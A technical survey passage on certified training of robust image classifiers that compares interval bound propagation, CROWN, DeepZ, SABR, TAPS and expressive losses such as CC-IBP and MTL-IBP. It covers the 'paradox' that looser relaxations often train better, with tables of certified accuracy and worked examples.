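In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, at a radius of 0.3, and then certified each trained network with all five. One of the relaxations, hBox, is a hybrid zonotope that treats affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly but encloses each unstable ReLU in a box. CROWN-IBP here refers only to its linear bound, with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

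| Trained with | Certified by IBP (%) | by hBox (%) | by CROWN-IBP (%) | by DeepZ (%) | by CROWN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 46.7 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| CROWN | 0.0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

(The original table swaps the DeepZ and CROWN headings, which contradicts the paper's main results. The columns above are in the corrected order.)

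Interval bounds certify none of the images on the CROWN-trained network, and DeepZ certifies only an eighth of them on the IBP-trained one. No relaxation certifies more images than the one used in training, except on the DeepZ-trained network, where CROWN does better.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure on IBP-trained networks to CROWN's adaptive lower line, which can fall below zero. IBP training fits the weights to a constant lower bound of zero instead. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval bounds gave a verified error of 70.10% and an average guaranteed margin of 2.13. CROWN-IBP with adaptive lines gave an error of 85.66% and an average margin of −12. Lyu and colleagues' faster version of CROWN, which goes back only one layer at a time, certified no images and gave an average margin of about −246,000.

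Setting the lower line to zero for every unstable neuron then reduced the errors to 70.01% for CROWN-IBP and 70.05% for the faster version, slightly better than IBP, as the theorem guarantees. The gain is tiny because most neurons in this network are inactive over the whole box, and every relaxation treats an inactive neuron exactly. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of the neurons are unstable, so the choice of relaxation makes a large difference.

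### The paradox

The choice of lines explains why CROWN does badly on a network trained with IBP, but not why training with CROWN produces a worse network even when CROWN also certifies it. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training.

Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. A value of 7 would mean that the relaxation certified every image at every radius up to 0.07. The other columns give certified accuracy when the same relaxation is used for training and certification, at a radius of 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the last two.

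| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, has the best result in every column, but this paradox mostly disappears at small radii. On a dense MNIST network at radius 0.1, DeepZ reached 92.5% and CROWN 91.6%, compared with 89.5% for IBP. Similarly, Wong and colleagues' linear bounds had beaten IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

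One objection is that an incomplete verifier may understate how robust the CROWN-trained networks are. Under a PGD attack, the MNIST networks trained with IBP and CROWN had accuracies of 89.7% and 84.3%, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 16.6 points in certified accuracy. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, avoided this problem by certifying every network with the same complete verifier. On an MNIST network with about 5,200 parameters, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 77.23% at a radius of 0.3 and CROWN training gave 66.69%. The CROWN-trained network's accuracy under attack was 66.70%, so the verifier left almost no images undecided, and the network is less robust than the IBP-trained one, at least at this size.

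### Too much regularisation, or too little

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularise the network at large radii by forcing the weights to stay small, as in the MNIST network whose weight norm shrank during training. Small weights may well have caused that network's poor result, but they could also have resulted from training that had already gone wrong.

A simple theorem by Jovanović and colleagues suggests that the trouble lies in the search for good weights. Let $\mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r)$ be the certified accuracy of a network with weights $\theta$ under relaxation $r$. If $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, then

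$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \epsilon, r_2).$$

This holds because the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images as $r_2$ when both use the best weights for $r_2$, and its own best weights do at least as well. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, some weights would let hBox match or beat the best IBP network, but training does not find them. The theorem does not cover CROWN with adaptive lines, which is sometimes looser than IBP. It also concerns the best possible certified accuracy, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images, so a difference in generalisation could still be part of the explanation.

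Balauca and colleagues suspect almost the reverse of Zhang's conjecture. They think large radii make many more neurons unstable, which makes certification much harder, and that tight relaxations then regularise too weakly to remove those neurons. No decisive test supports either idea.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues propose that, besides tightness, it matters whether a relaxation's bounds change continuously with the weights and how complicated that change is.

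A network with one weight $w$ shows the first problem. Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The true minimum is 1 whenever $w \le 1$, and IBP finds it exactly. CROWN uses the lower line 0 when $w \le 0$, which also gives 1. As soon as $w$ is positive, the adaptive rule switches to the line $x + w$, whose minimum is $w - 1$, and the bound becomes

$$b(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \le 0, \\ w & \text{if } w > 0. \end{cases}$$

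At $w = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient is +1. Lowering $w$ to 0 would raise the bound to 1, but training follows the gradient and increases $w$, so it must reach $w = 1$ to get the same bound.

hBox has a different kind of jump. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ and the output is their difference, which is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox forgets that they are equal and gives a lower bound of $-1 - w$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ they become stable, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps. DeepZ's slope $u/(u - l)$ tends to 1 as $l$ approaches zero and to 0 as $u$ approaches zero, so its relaxation blends into the stable cases.

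The second property, sensitivity, is meant to explain why DeepZ trains badly despite being continuous. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of $\delta$. For IBP and hBox, each piece of such a function is linear. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by slopes $u/(u - l)$ that themselves depend on $\delta$, so the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach

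$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer and $B$ is the number of ReLU-and-affine pairs after the first. In a dense network with five affine layers of 400 neurons, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$. Functions of such high degree can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But the formula is only an upper limit on the degree, and it ignores the coefficients, so a function with a huge degree may still be nearly straight over the distance of one training step.

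In 2021, Lee and colleagues offered a related explanation based on smoothness, meaning how much the loss varies along the path training takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind it assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, one whose rate of change has a fixed limit, and that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of discontinuity most directly by modifying IBP itself. They widened every interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ on each side before each ReLU, and also built versions that widen the intervals by less, but by an amount that changes in jumps. The number of jumps is adjustable. The versions with jumps are always tighter, so if they train worse, the jumps must be the cause. With $\omega = 2$ on the MNIST network, the continuous version had an average certified accuracy of 73.4% over four runs. The version with few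 jumps reached 78.3%, but accuracy was 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, no better than answering "one" for every image. Many large jumps can therefore ruin training, but a few are worth accepting for a tighter bound. When $\omega$ was only 0.01, the jumps did no measurable harm.

The evidence on the real relaxations is weaker. IBP is the only one of the five that is both continuous and insensitive, so any other property that only IBP has would fit the results equally well. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the others. For example, always using CROWN's lower line $z$ for unstable neurons removes the adaptive switch but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes inactive. Removing that jump as well makes the relaxation much looser. None of the repaired relaxations beat IBP, and almost every repair made another property worse. The explanation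 has nonetheless become standard, and De Palma still attributes the success of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

### How interval training tightens its own bounds

Even if tight relaxations are hard to optimise, it remains surprising that such loose bounds work so well. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how IBP training changes the weights until interval bounds are nearly exact. They start with networks that have no ReLUs, for which the smallest box around the true outputs is easy to compute. For weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the radius of that optimal box and the radius that IBP gives are

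$$r^* = |W_L \cdots W_1|\,\epsilon, \qquad r^{\mathrm{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. The optimal box multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, whereas IBP removes the signs first. Propagation tightness is the ratio

$$\tau = \frac{r^*}{r^{\mathrm{IBP}}},$$

computed separately for each output. It is 1 if interval bounds are exact and close to 0 if they are very loose. For a network with ReLUs, Mao and colleagues compute the ratio for an infinitely small box around an image, where the network is linear. On a small MNIST network, this was within 0.5% of the exact ratio up to the training radius of 0.05.

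A bound can become more precise, giving a higher $\tau$, because the network has lost part of a useful cancellation. If the ReLUs are removed from the example network in the earlier sections, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both contain $x_1 + x_2$, so their difference does not depend on the input. The optimal radius is 0 and the interval radius is 4, so $\tau = 0$. Lowering the weight of $x_1$ in $z_1$ to 0.5 leaves $-0.5x_1$ in the difference. The optimal radius is then 0.5 and the interval radius 3.5, so $\tau$ rises to 1/7.

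Interval bounds are exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, so that none cancel. If no weight is zero and the network has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when $d = 10$.

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two layers with $n$ hidden neurons between them, the expected optimal radius divided by the expected interval radius is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.056 for 500 neurons, and this ratio falls exponentially with depth. Scaling all the weights changes both radii by the same factor, so Shi and colleagues' initialisation keeps the intervals from exploding but does not make them more accurate. Mao and colleagues prove that the gradient of the IBP loss favours a higher $\tau$, but only for linear networks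 and under several other conditions.

They then measured tightness on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with different methods. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates smaller boxes around points found by an attack. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | 2/255: $\tau$ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | 8/255: $\tau$ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
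|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls at both radii as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP has by far the tightest intervals but the lowest certified accuracy, so most of that tightness is unnecessary if a stronger verifier checks the network afterwards. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. This matches the paradox, which appears mainly at large radii.

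Inactive neurons are another drawback of training with loose bounds. Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an activation that has a slight slope below zero early in training and becomes flat above a learned threshold. A neuron above that threshold can block changes to the input while still producing a useful non-zero value. With IBP training on CIFAR-10, interval-certified accuracy rose from 44.81% to 52.16% at 2/255 and from 29.19% to 32.74% at 8/255. With CROWN-IBP training, the gains were less than two percentage points.

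Tightness also helps explain the choice of architecture. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 using IBP, and certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening CNN7 kept improving certified training accuracy up to 16 times the usual width, but the gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised certified test accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. They report that extra width helped in every setting, but in their table the accuracy for IBP at 8/255 fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

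### What tighter relaxations allow a network to compute

If interval bounds force a network to give up useful cancellations, tighter relaxations should leave it more freedom. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions a ReLU network can compute while a relaxation still gives its exact output range on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise-linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. Expressivity in this sense is unrelated to the "expressive losses" of later training methods.

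For a single input, the absolute value separates intervals from linear bounds. One way to build it is $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On $[-1, 1]$, each ReLU has the range $[0, 1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0, 2]$, although the true range is $[0, 1]$. Linear upper bounds recover the exact maximum because the two slopes cancel:

$$|x| \;\le\; \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{1 - x}{2} = 1.$$

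Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that interval bounds cannot exactly analyse any finite ReLU network that computes $|x|$. Baader and colleagues show that every function of one input that only rises or only falls has some network that intervals can analyse exactly. CROWN with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 can also do this for every convex function, as can the triangle relaxation. The triangle relaxation can exactly analyse exponentially more networks for the same convex function, which might make a good one easier to find. Multi-neuron relaxations, which enclose several ReLUs jointly, can exactly analyse some network for every piecewise linear function of one input.

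With two inputs, even the triangle fails on a function as simple as the maximum, $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$, the upper line gives

$$\max(x, y) \;\le\; y + \frac{x - y + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5,$$

while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem on all boxes, as long as the relaxation treats each neuron separately. Yet the exact range is trivial to find by other means: the function never decreases in either input, so we only need to evaluate it at two corners of the box.

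These limits apply to exact analysis. Earlier work showed that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with interval bounds accurate to within any chosen error. Interval training therefore has no absolute ceiling on certified accuracy, but the required networks may be very large or hard to find. Baader and colleagues conclude that tighter relaxations could produce better networks of the same size if someone solved the optimisation problem.

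### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tried to solve it by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss $L(\theta)$ with

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta').$$

Smoothing removes jumps from the loss and makes narrow local minima shallower. If $\sigma$ is too small, the problems remain, and if it is too large, the useful minima also disappear.

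In the one-weight example, smoothing reverses the misleading gradient. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope of the averaged bound at $w = 0.1$ is

$$\Phi(0.2) - \frac{\varphi(0.2)}{0.5} = 0.58 - 0.78 = -0.20,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and its density. The second term comes from the jump. Training now lowers $w$ towards the better side, whereas the original slope of +1 pushed it away.

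No one can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE, short for policy gradients with parameter-based exploration, adds and subtracts the same random change $e_i$, compares the two losses, and sums the results:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) \;\propto\; \sum_i e_i \left[ L(\theta + e_i) - L(\theta - e_i) \right].$$

The method needs only loss values, so it can detect jumps in the loss and works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. Training started from adversarially trained networks and used 256 weight samples per step. The table shows certified accuracy for the tiny network, which has 5,200 parameters on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10.

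| Benchmark, radius | IBP, ordinary gradient (%) | CROWN, ordinary gradient (%) | IBP, PGPE (%) | CROWN, PGPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, which supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting three to four points worse. This may be because an adversarially trained network is a poor starting point for interval bounds. Ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four at the larger radii.

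The other approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE but cannot detect jumps. In the one-weight example, it would give an average slope of +0.58 and still move $w$ the wrong way. Its success on real networks therefore suggests that jumps are not the whole problem. These are the certified accuracies on a larger five-layer network, CNN5, and a wider version of it, compared with the best method tested that combines attacks and interval bounds:

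| Benchmark, radius | Parameters | IBP (%) | CROWN, ordinary gradient (%) | Best combined method (%) | CROWN, RGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 96.28 | 97.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 53.81 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | – | – | 56.36 | 59.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 13.92 | – | 18.07 | 19.73 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 166,000 | 87.71 | – | 88.68 | 87.04 |
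| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 281,000 | 29.12 | – | 29.62 | 25.25 |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS beats every other method on the same network. Most of its lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 comes from the tight bounds, since CROWN with ordinary gradients was already almost eight points ahead and smoothing added less than two. At large radii, CROWN with RGS does worse than plain IBP. Starting from an IBP-trained network raised its certified accuracy to 88.69% on MNIST and 29.25% on CIFAR-10, about level with the combined methods.

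Computation is the main obstacle. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN and RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 GPU-hours for the 160 epochs, while IBP needed one hour on a single GPU of the same type. RGS only doubles the time, so most of the extra computation comes from CROWN. PGPE took around 840 GPU-hours for the CIFAR-10 network with 6,800 parameters. Balauca and colleagues lacked the compute to train CNN7, which has about 17 million parameters, with CROWN. On that network, a combined method reaches 63.24% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.73% on Tiny ImageNet, well above the best results with smoothing.

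## Methods that combine attacks with interval bounds

Since about 2020, most leading methods have combined interval bounds with attacks, because tight relaxations are hard to optimise and require too much computation for CNN7. Interval bounds alone overestimate the worst-case loss so much that training to reduce them lowers clean accuracy. Attacks underestimate the loss, so combining the two can give a value close to the true worst case without much extra computation.

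Combining attacks with interval bounds makes the training loss unsound. The loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves robustness, even on the training images. As with Wong and colleagues' randomly estimated bounds, this doesn't affect the final certificate, which comes from a verifier that examines the finished network. But the verifier must be stronger, because interval bounds alone fail to certify many of the images on which these networks are robust. Researchers therefore use branch and bound.

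In the small example network from the earlier sections, an attack finds the true minimum margin of 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. Interval bounds guarantee only a margin of at least −2, which gives a loss of 2.13. The methods in this section differ in where they fall between these two results.

### Attacks on hidden layers, and a penalty on unstable neurons

Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. COLT encloses the values that a hidden layer can take in a relaxation, searches the relaxation for the worst point, and trains the remaining layers on that point. An ordinary attack searches the box of allowed inputs instead. Each training stage moves the relaxation one layer deeper and freezes the layers before it. The relaxation contains points that no real input produces, but a verifier must also account for such points, so it helps if the later layers are robust to them.

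COLT uses DeepZ's zonotopes instead of boxes. In the example network, the zonotope is exact before the first ReLU, so an attack there still finds a margin of 1. After the first ReLU, the zonotope also contains points that no allowed input produces, and an attack finds a margin of 0.25, which is also the margin that a full zonotope analysis guarantees.

IBP-R, which De Palma and others proposed in 2022, attacks the input as usual, though over a larger region than the one it has to defend. Interval bounds enter only through a penalty on unstable neurons. If $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the interval bounds on the input of neuron $j$, the loss is, up to a scaling by the batch size,

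$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) + \lambda \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} u_j\, |l_j|.$$

Each term is twice the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU, so a smaller penalty makes the network easier to verify. The formula printed in De Palma (2026) lacks the absolute value and, as written, would reward large triangles. In the example network, $z_2$ has the interval $[-1, 3]$ and contributes 3, while $p$ has the interval $[-2, 5]$ and contributes 10. The contribution from $p$ is spurious because its true range is $[1, 2]$. The penalty therefore favours networks with tighter intervals and fewer neurons that really change sign.

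Both methods make the intervals only slightly tighter. This seems to be enough at small radii, where branch and bound can resolve the remaining cases, but not on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where both do worse than plain IBP.

### A small box around the attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed a method that works at both small and large radii. SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, computes ordinary interval bounds, but only for a small part of the allowed box. It first chooses a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and runs a PGD attack to find a damaging point $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$. It then moves this point inward just far enough for a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it to fit inside the allowed box:

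$$x_\lambda = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}_{(1-\lambda)\epsilon}(x)}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

Finally, it propagates the small box $\mathcal{C}_{\lambda\epsilon}(x_\lambda)$ through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss from the resulting margins. The small box always contains the attack point. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the method becomes adversarial training, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is IBP.

In the example network, the margin has its minimum of 1 at the centre $(0, 0)$, so suppose the attack stays there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both inputs lie in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so $z_1$ lies in $[2.8, 3.2]$ and $z_2$ in $[0.8, 1.2]$, and both ReLUs are stable. Interval bounds still don't account for the link between the two neurons, so the upper bound on $p$ is $3.2 - 0.8 = 2.4$, and the margin is at least 0.6. The loss is 0.44, not far above the true 0.31. For a general $\lambda$ up to one half, the guaranteed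 margin is $1 - 4\lambda$. For larger $\lambda$, $z_2$ is unstable and the guaranteed margin is $-2\lambda$, which reaches the usual −2 at the full radius.

The loss can be unsound on the same network. If a poor attack stopped at $(-1, -1)$, where the margin is 2, the small box would be centred at $(-0.9, -0.9)$ and would guarantee a margin of 1.6. The loss would be 0.18, well below the true worst-case loss, because the small box excludes the inputs that produce the worst case.

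Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. For example, a ReLU whose input interval is centred at −1 always outputs zero when the radius is 1, but its output interval is $[0, 1]$ when the radius is 2 and $[0, 3]$ when it is 4. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU grows faster than linearly whenever negative centres are more common than positive centres of the same size. This fits trained networks, where most neurons are inactive on a typical image. Affine layers are linear in the radius, but most of them multiply it by a factor between 10 and 100, so early differences grow quickly.

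The size of the output box affects clean accuracy because the interval loss depends on the box's radius as well as the margin at its centre. A smaller box leaves training freer to improve the margin. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with $\lambda = 0.05$.

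The neurons of the trained networks show the same compromise. According to interval bounds over the whole allowed box, 65.5% of the neurons were unstable after PGD training, 3.7% after SABR and 1.2% after IBP. On individual images, 35.9% of the neurons were active in the SABR network, compared with 36.5% in the PGD network and 26.2% in the IBP network. SABR therefore removes most of the instability that makes verification hard, without switching off as many neurons as IBP does.

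Müller and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.0125 to 1 and certified the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with boxes, with DeepPoly and with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. At $\lambda = 1$ the three verifiers gave nearly the same result. As $\lambda$ fell, clean accuracy rose, but the accuracy certified with boxes dropped quickly, even though training still used boxes. The accuracy certified with DeepPoly fell more slowly. Certified accuracy rose at first only with MN-BaB, then fell when $\lambda$ became very small. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the verifier, and with boxes alone there would have been no reason to move away from IBP.

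The tightness of a trained network's intervals seems to depend mainly on the absolute size of the propagated box, $\lambda\epsilon$, and much less on the radius the network has to withstand, $\epsilon$. Mao and colleagues found this when they varied both in their study of interval training.

### An attack on the later layers

SABR reduces the errors that build up in interval analysis by starting from a smaller box. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network into a feature extractor (the earlier layers) and a classifier (the rest) and uses interval analysis only for the extractor. This gives a box $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ for the features, and a PGD attack then searches that box for the worst point $\hat{z}$. The box is too large, but the attack may miss the worst point in it, so the two errors partly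 cancel.

This resembles COLT with boxes in place of zonotopes, but TAPS trains both parts together. That requires a gradient for the feature extractor, which affects the loss only by moving the walls of the box in which the attack searches. No exact derivative of the attack point with respect to the walls is available. The obvious substitute gives a wall a gradient of 1 if the attack point touches it and 0 otherwise. Many attack points lie in the interior, however, so most gradients would be zero, and a tiny movement of the wall could switch one on or off. TAPS uses a smoother rule, called a gradient connector:

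$$\frac{\partial \hat{z}_i}{\partial \underline{z}_i} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat{z}_i - \underline{z}_i}{c\,(\overline{z}_i - \underline{z}_i)}\right), \qquad c = 0.5.$$

The lower bound of a feature's interval gets a gradient of 1 if the attack chose a point at that bound, and this gradient falls to 0 as the point moves to the middle of the interval. The same rule applies in reverse to the upper bound. For example, if a feature lies in $[0, 4]$ and the attack chose 1, the lower bound gets a gradient of 0.5 and the upper bound gets a gradient of 0.

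TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a single attack on the cross-entropy can miss a misclassified point. Suppose there are three classes and the box contains one point with margins 0.2 and 0.2 and another with margins −0.1 and 3. The first point has the higher loss, 0.97 against 0.77, so a single attack selects it, even though only the second is misclassified. Separate attacks find the smallest margin for each class, −0.1 and 0.2, which give a combined loss of 1.07. No single point has this loss, but it is built from the smallest margins, and the network is robust only if these are all positive.

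The full training objective multiplies the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss. The product rule shows what this does:

$$\nabla (L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}) = L_{\mathrm{IBP}} \nabla L_{\mathrm{TAPS}} + L_{\mathrm{TAPS}} \nabla L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

If an image's interval loss is far above its TAPS loss, the TAPS gradient gets the greater weight. Mao and colleagues intend training to rely on interval bounds for images that are easy to certify and on the more precise TAPS estimate for harder ones.

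On a small three-layer network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. But TAPS can only avoid errors that would arise after the split. In the example network, splitting after the first hidden layer gives the box $h_1 \in [1, 5]$, $h_2 \in [0, 3]$. An attack can reach the impossible corner $h_1 = 5$, $h_2 = 0$, where the margin is −2, the same as with plain intervals. The box does not record how the two neurons depend on each other, and an attack on the later layers cannot recover this. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box. According to *CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for certified training, this reduces the regularisation further.

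### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether such elaborate constructions are necessary. They call a family of losses $L_\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, expressive if it meets three conditions:

- $L_0$ is the loss at the attack point, and $L_1$ is the certified loss.
- $L_\alpha$ always lies between these two.
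- $L_\alpha$ changes continuously and never decreases as $\alpha$ grows.

The number $\alpha$, which they call the over-approximation coefficient, sets how much the interval bounds count. SABR meets the definition with $\alpha = \lambda$. But there are much simpler ways to meet it, which need only one attack and one interval pass over the full box. Write $m_i$ for the margins at the attack point, $\underline{m}_i$ for the interval margins, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ for the corresponding losses. CC-IBP, where CC stands for convex combination, mixes the margins:

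$$L_{\mathrm{CC}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\, m_i + \alpha\, \underline{m}_i]}\Big).$$

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, mixes the losses, and Exp-IBP mixes their logarithms, which puts $\alpha$ in the exponent:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{Exp}} = L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

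In the example network with $\alpha = 0.1$, CC-IBP mixes the margins 1 and −2 to get $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, which gives a loss of 0.40. MTL-IBP mixes the corresponding losses, 0.31 and 2.13, to get 0.49. The CC-IBP loss is lower because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margin, so its curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. At a margin of 0.7, the CC-IBP loss is on the curve and the MTL-IBP loss is on the line. De Palma and colleagues prove that the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for any convex loss function. The Exp-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss either, because a weighted geometric mean is at most the corresponding arithmetic mean.

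The same value of $\alpha$ therefore has a different effect in each method. The last column of the table gives the $\alpha$ each method would need to match MTL-IBP's loss in the example network.

| Method | What $\alpha$ controls | Loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha$ for a loss of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp-IBP | mix of log-losses | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| CC-IBP | mix of margins | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| SABR | size of the box | 0.44 | 0.14 |
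| MTL-IBP | mix of losses | 0.49 | 0.10 |

All four values exceed the true worst-case loss of 0.31 because the attack in this example finds the worst-case input. With a weak attack and a small $\alpha$, they could fall below 0.31.

The formulas resemble older ones. Gowal and colleagues also mixed two losses, but one was the loss on the unaltered image, and the weights changed during training. CROWN-IBP mixes margins, but both sets are sound bounds. In the newer formulas, $\alpha$ stays constant throughout training, and the attack can be crude. De Palma and colleagues took a single large gradient step from a random starting point, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they used eight steps.

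Fan and Li had already tried the MTL-IBP loss in 2021, as a baseline with $\alpha = 0.5$. They trained in stages, much as COLT does, and certified 26.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 using interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same loss and $\alpha$. They attribute the improvement to the initialisation and regularisation of Shi and colleagues and to not training in stages. The difference of about eight points is larger than most differences between losses.

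### Choosing α

The best $\alpha$ varies by a factor of a hundred between benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ near 0.5 gave the best balance of clean and certified accuracy for all three losses. At 2/255, the best $\alpha$ was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a narrow range around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so the network has to be easier to verify from the start.

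Interval margins in a deep network can be so negative that they dominate the CC-IBP loss even with a weight of one per cent, until training tightens the bounds. For example, if the attack finds a margin of 1 and interval bounds guarantee only −500, CC-IBP with $\alpha = 0.01$ uses a margin of about −4.

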